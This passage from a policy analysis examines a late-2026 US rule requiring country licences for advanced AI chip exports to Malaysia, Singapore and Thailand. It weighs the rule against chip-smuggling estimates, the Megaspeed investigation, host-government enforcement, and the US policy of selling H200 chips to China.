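The rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement. It also drops a control on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) and several licence exceptions.

The two pieces BIS kept are an exception for the manufacture of advanced computing chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The exception may serve some of the purposes of the 2025 draft's supply-chain exemptions. Because of the rule's worldwide reach, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia remains under US jurisdiction.

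BIS also tightened the checks required of companies that manufacture and package chips. They must presume that any advanced chip a customer asks them to work on is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. Singapore and Malaysia now need one, so a chip designer there could find it harder to get a factory to take its order, even if it does not design AI chips.

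### Four buyers in Johor

If four companies each wanted 2,000 H100s delivered to Johor, each order would come to 31.6 million TPP, above both the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit and the new data-centre threshold.

| Buyer | Diffusion Rule as written | After May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned cloud company with no Chinese customers | No separate licence if it held universal validated status and kept within the 7% limit for Malaysia; otherwise a licence | No licence | No licence, but the seller files reports |
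| Malaysian operator with local customers | Licence, using 4% of Malaysia's quota, or national validated status | No licence; BIS expected the seller to resolve any red flags | Country licence |
| Malaysian operator renting all 2,000 chips to a Chinese company | Same routes as the other Malaysian operator, with limited restrictions on cloud access | No licence unless someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Licence under both the country and data-centre controls; the second does not apply to recommender systems |
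| Chinese-owned subsidiary | Licence, under the near-ban on Chinese buyers | Licence, according to BIS, though many sellers were unsure | Licence |

In BIS's view, the Chinese-owned subsidiary needed a licence throughout. Its position became clearer in 2026 but did not improve. The Malaysian company renting to a Chinese customer lost the most, because its business had generally been legal and now needs permission on two grounds.

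The American company is less restricted than it was under the Diffusion Rule. It no longer has to keep 93% of its computing power outside Malaysia, so it could put 100,000 H100s in Johor without owning 1.4 million worldwide. But the data-centre control applies to it too. If it rented 2,000 of those chips to a Chinese developer, it would face the same licence requirement for that use as its Malaysian competitor.

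For the Malaysian operator with local customers, the comparison with the Diffusion Rule is mixed. The quota is gone, so BIS could in principle approve 100,000 chips for a single Malaysian company without an agreement between governments. But small buyers may be worse off, because Morrison Foerster names only the manufacturing exception as surviving. A university in Kuala Lumpur would seem to need a licence for a single eight-chip server, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without one.

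## What supporters and opponents of country licensing disagree about

The November 2026 rule has support in Congress and parts of the administration, while most of its burden falls on companies and governments in Southeast Asia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on the day it came out. The committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for Chinese firms, according to Al Jazeera's *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

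The supporters' best argument is that the government learns who the buyer is from a licence application before the chips ship, rather than from an investigation afterwards. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but requested Nvidia's records of sales to the company only in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). If chip exports to Malaysia and Singapore had required country licences then, BIS would have had the details of each order as it came in.

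Nvidia has played down chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighs nearly two tons. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Opponents of licensing have a better argument, which holds even if smuggling is common. Licensing makes honest buyers wait, but a smuggler can lie on a licence application as easily as on a customer certificate.

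Data-centre companies were more cautious in their first reactions. "It's still an interim rule," said Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, *Fortune*).

The region's governments took different positions. Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and opened talks with Washington about the details. Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub, and would look more closely at data centres. Malaysia had already introduced its own permit in 2025, and three days before the rule came out, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had since left the country.

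### How many chips are smuggled

The main published estimates cover all chips smuggled into China without breaking the total down by transit country, so they can show that smuggling is large but not how much of it involves Malaysia or Thailand.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulates two smuggling methods many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random each time. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large volumes directly from server makers and ship part of them to China. The inputs came from press investigations where possible and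 were otherwise guesses.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer and higher estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 13 times the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given Malaysia, and roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

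Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one probably handles, which gave a median of 700,000.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming every alleged case is true, the total would be about 350,000 if those cases were 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons may be reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

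The estimates also share inputs, which makes their rough agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure, but Epoch AI took its ranges for the number and size of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS number as its starting point.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors say explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China, but also that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case is Megaspeed, for which Epoch AI used a range that starts at zero.

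Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore can't replace these estimates. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore but said that shipments there made up less than 2%. The 18% is based on where Nvidia sent the bill. A multinational that buys through a Singapore office can be billed there for servers that go straight from a factory to a data centre in another country. Some of those servers may have ended up in China, but the billing figure doesn't show whether they did.

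### The Singapore server case and Megaspeed

The three men arrested in Singapore's server case are charged with fraud, though the case is often cited as one of smuggling. CNAS, for instance, describes them as suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors have to show that the men deceived their suppliers about where the servers would go, but not that Nvidia chips reached China. A conviction would still support the argument for licensing, because it would show that buyers had got past sellers' checks by lying.

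Ang reports a much larger allegation, that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia didn't count. Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks without their processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there but doesn't show where they went.

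US agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June 2025 and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but gave a warning for knowingly supplying inaccurate information. The government has barred Huang from returning to Singapore. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

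On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS will presume denial of any application to supply them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, which is a lower standard than a court would apply. It did not say in the listing that Megaspeed had diverted any.

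Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors. A credible count would settle much of the dispute by showing whether the chips are in the data centres. The American and Singaporean investigations were both still open on 24 November, when Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, discussed the case in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

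### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Much of the argument about Megaspeed confuses smuggling chips into China, which was illegal, with renting them out in Malaysia, which was generally legal until November 2026. Epoch AI leaves rentals out of its estimate for this reason, so its figure of 660,000 does not show how much computing power Chinese companies were using in Johor.

The country licence helps BIS prevent smuggling by letting it turn down suspicious buyers. It also gives BIS a record of which company received which chips, so inspectors know what they should find in the building. A licensed buyer could still ship its servers to China after delivery. CNAS therefore proposed that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and noted that BIS could already make regular proof a condition of a licence. Under that condition, 50,000 missing chips would come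 to light within months.

For rentals, the country licence adds fairly little to the worldwide data-centre control. Opponents can reasonably argue that if the main worry is Chinese companies training models on rented chips, BIS could have issued the data-centre control alone, without requiring a licence for chips sold to a Malaysian hospital with no Chinese customers. Supporters can answer that the data-centre control depends on what the seller knows, while a country licence lets BIS ask about customers before the chips arrive. But the country licence covers only the five named countries, and a company that wants to hide its Chinese customers can set up somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce can add that country later, but by then the chips will have arrived.

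Some proposals for catching smugglers would be less restrictive than licensing. CNAS suggested requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. Notification would give BIS most of the information that a licence provides without making buyers wait for permission, but BIS would have no chance to refuse a transaction.

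### Whether the host governments can police the trade

Malaysia made the most concrete attempt to show that it could control the trade on its own. On 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported the US draft, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia would need a permit. It relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice for items that are not on Malaysia's control list if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse them.

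The permit fills a gap in Malaysian law by making it easier to prosecute smugglers. But it applies when chips leave the country, so Malaysian officials don't check buyers when the chips come in, and it doesn't cover renting. Smugglers who relabel servers as tea or toys, as some Chinese sellers have described doing, also won't apply for a permit. In November 2026 the ministry was still trying to find out whether chips imported earlier had been re-exported, which suggests it hadn't been keeping track of them.

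Singapore has the stronger record on enforcement. It charged the three men in the server case and took part in the inspection of Megaspeed. But its police enforce Singapore's laws, and Wong said the Singaporean investigation was focusing on whether Megaspeed had broken those, while the American authorities pursued their own case. A company can break US export rules without committing an offence in Singapore, so Singapore may have nothing to prosecute. Its government says it does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but that policy does not itself make doing so an offence.

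Supporters of licensing think Washington should not rely so heavily on these governments' customs data, courts and willingness to upset investors. The Megaspeed case only partly supports their view. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024 but did not list it until late 2026, and some of that delay was in Washington.

Singapore is trying to negotiate easier access. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to advanced American technologies. The agreement does not exempt Singapore from the licence requirement.

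The United Arab Emirates shows what a country can get from such talks. In July 2026 Commerce approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates* (2026). BIS cited the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion, but also mentioned their military partnership with the United States and their promise to match their domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. Singapore could offer something similar, but Malaysia and Thailand might find it harder, and stricter customs inspections alone may not be enough to get the same terms.

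### What licensing costs

Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, published in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, that the new rule could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". Garekar made this forecast before the rule took effect. The damage depends mostly on how fast BIS decides applications and how many it refuses, and neither can be judged from a few weeks of licensing.

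The exemption for American companies makes the effect of country licensing on total investment harder to predict than its effect on local firms. Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants 500 H100s by March. A Malaysian data-centre company has to apply for a licence and can't promise a delivery date, while an American cloud provider can order the chips at once and file its reports. The bank will probably rent from the American company, in which case the Malaysian company loses the customer, but Malaysia may still get the building, the power contract and the construction jobs.

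Supporters justify the exemption for American providers on security grounds. A company headquartered in the United States is within reach of American courts, and its managers can go to prison for diverting chips. But the exemption also gives American providers a commercial advantage over their competitors, and even a Malaysian company with a clean record and no Chinese customers has no equivalent way to earn an exemption.

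BIS's capacity is a more practical concern. CNAS put the agency's 2025 budget at $191 million and found that its enforcement funding had shrunk in real terms even as its duties grew. Profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than twice the roughly $55 million that BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year. The White House requested $313 million for the agency's 2026 budget.

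Country licensing will add a lot of work for BIS. When BIS changed its policy on certain chip sales to China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year. The country licence could bring far more because it covers even single servers and local resales. BIS may then have to choose between long waits and cursory reviews. An agency with too few inspectors could reasonably prefer to spend new money on visiting data centres rather than reviewing applications.

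Opponents also warn that buyers will turn to Chinese chips, as critics of the Diffusion Rule did in early 2025. The evidence up to 2025 is mostly against this. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that were developed entirely in China and whose training hardware was known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese developers would be unlikely to pay that if Huawei's processors were easy to get and nearly as good.

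A company in Bangkok that BIS has refused a license can't buy Nvidia's chips, so it has to buy Chinese ones or rent computing power from an American company. Some governments in the region have at least considered Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, though the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. The risk that buyers will turn to Chinese chips probably grows as BIS refuses more licenses and Huawei produces more chips.

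### Selling the same chips to China

Supporters have the most trouble explaining why the United States now allows some of these chips to go to China. Since 15 January 2026, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to buyers in China and Macau, instead of presuming that it would refuse.

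The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are over the limit. The seller must certify that American customers will not face delays and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

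The relaxed policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company that wants 2,000 H200s is therefore more likely to get a licence if it puts them in Shanghai than if its subsidiary puts them in Johor, where American officials could inspect them more easily. A university in Kuala Lumpur also needs a licence, even for eight H200s.

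Supporters can defend part of this. The January rule didn't give China free access, because every sale still needs a licence and the government knows who the buyer is, whereas it knows neither the buyer nor the use of smuggled chips. Smuggled chips are also often better than H200s. Epoch AI thinks Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 and most of those missing from Megaspeed. A rule meant to keep Blackwells out of China is therefore consistent with selling it H200s.

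This defence works for Blackwells but not for older chips, which the country licence also covers. If BIS is prepared to approve H200s for a screened company in Shanghai, the security case for delaying the same chips for a Malaysian company is weak. BIS could have set the country licence threshold at 21,000 TPP, which would have exempted H100s and H200s and reduced its own workload.

Legal chip sales to China may also reduce smuggling, which is one aim of country licensing. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. Grey-market demand seemed to fall after Washington lifted the restriction, according to Epoch AI, but China then limited H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling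 picked up again. H200 sales could similarly reduce grey-market demand for older chips, but they would have less effect on demand for Blackwells, which Chinese companies still can't buy legally.
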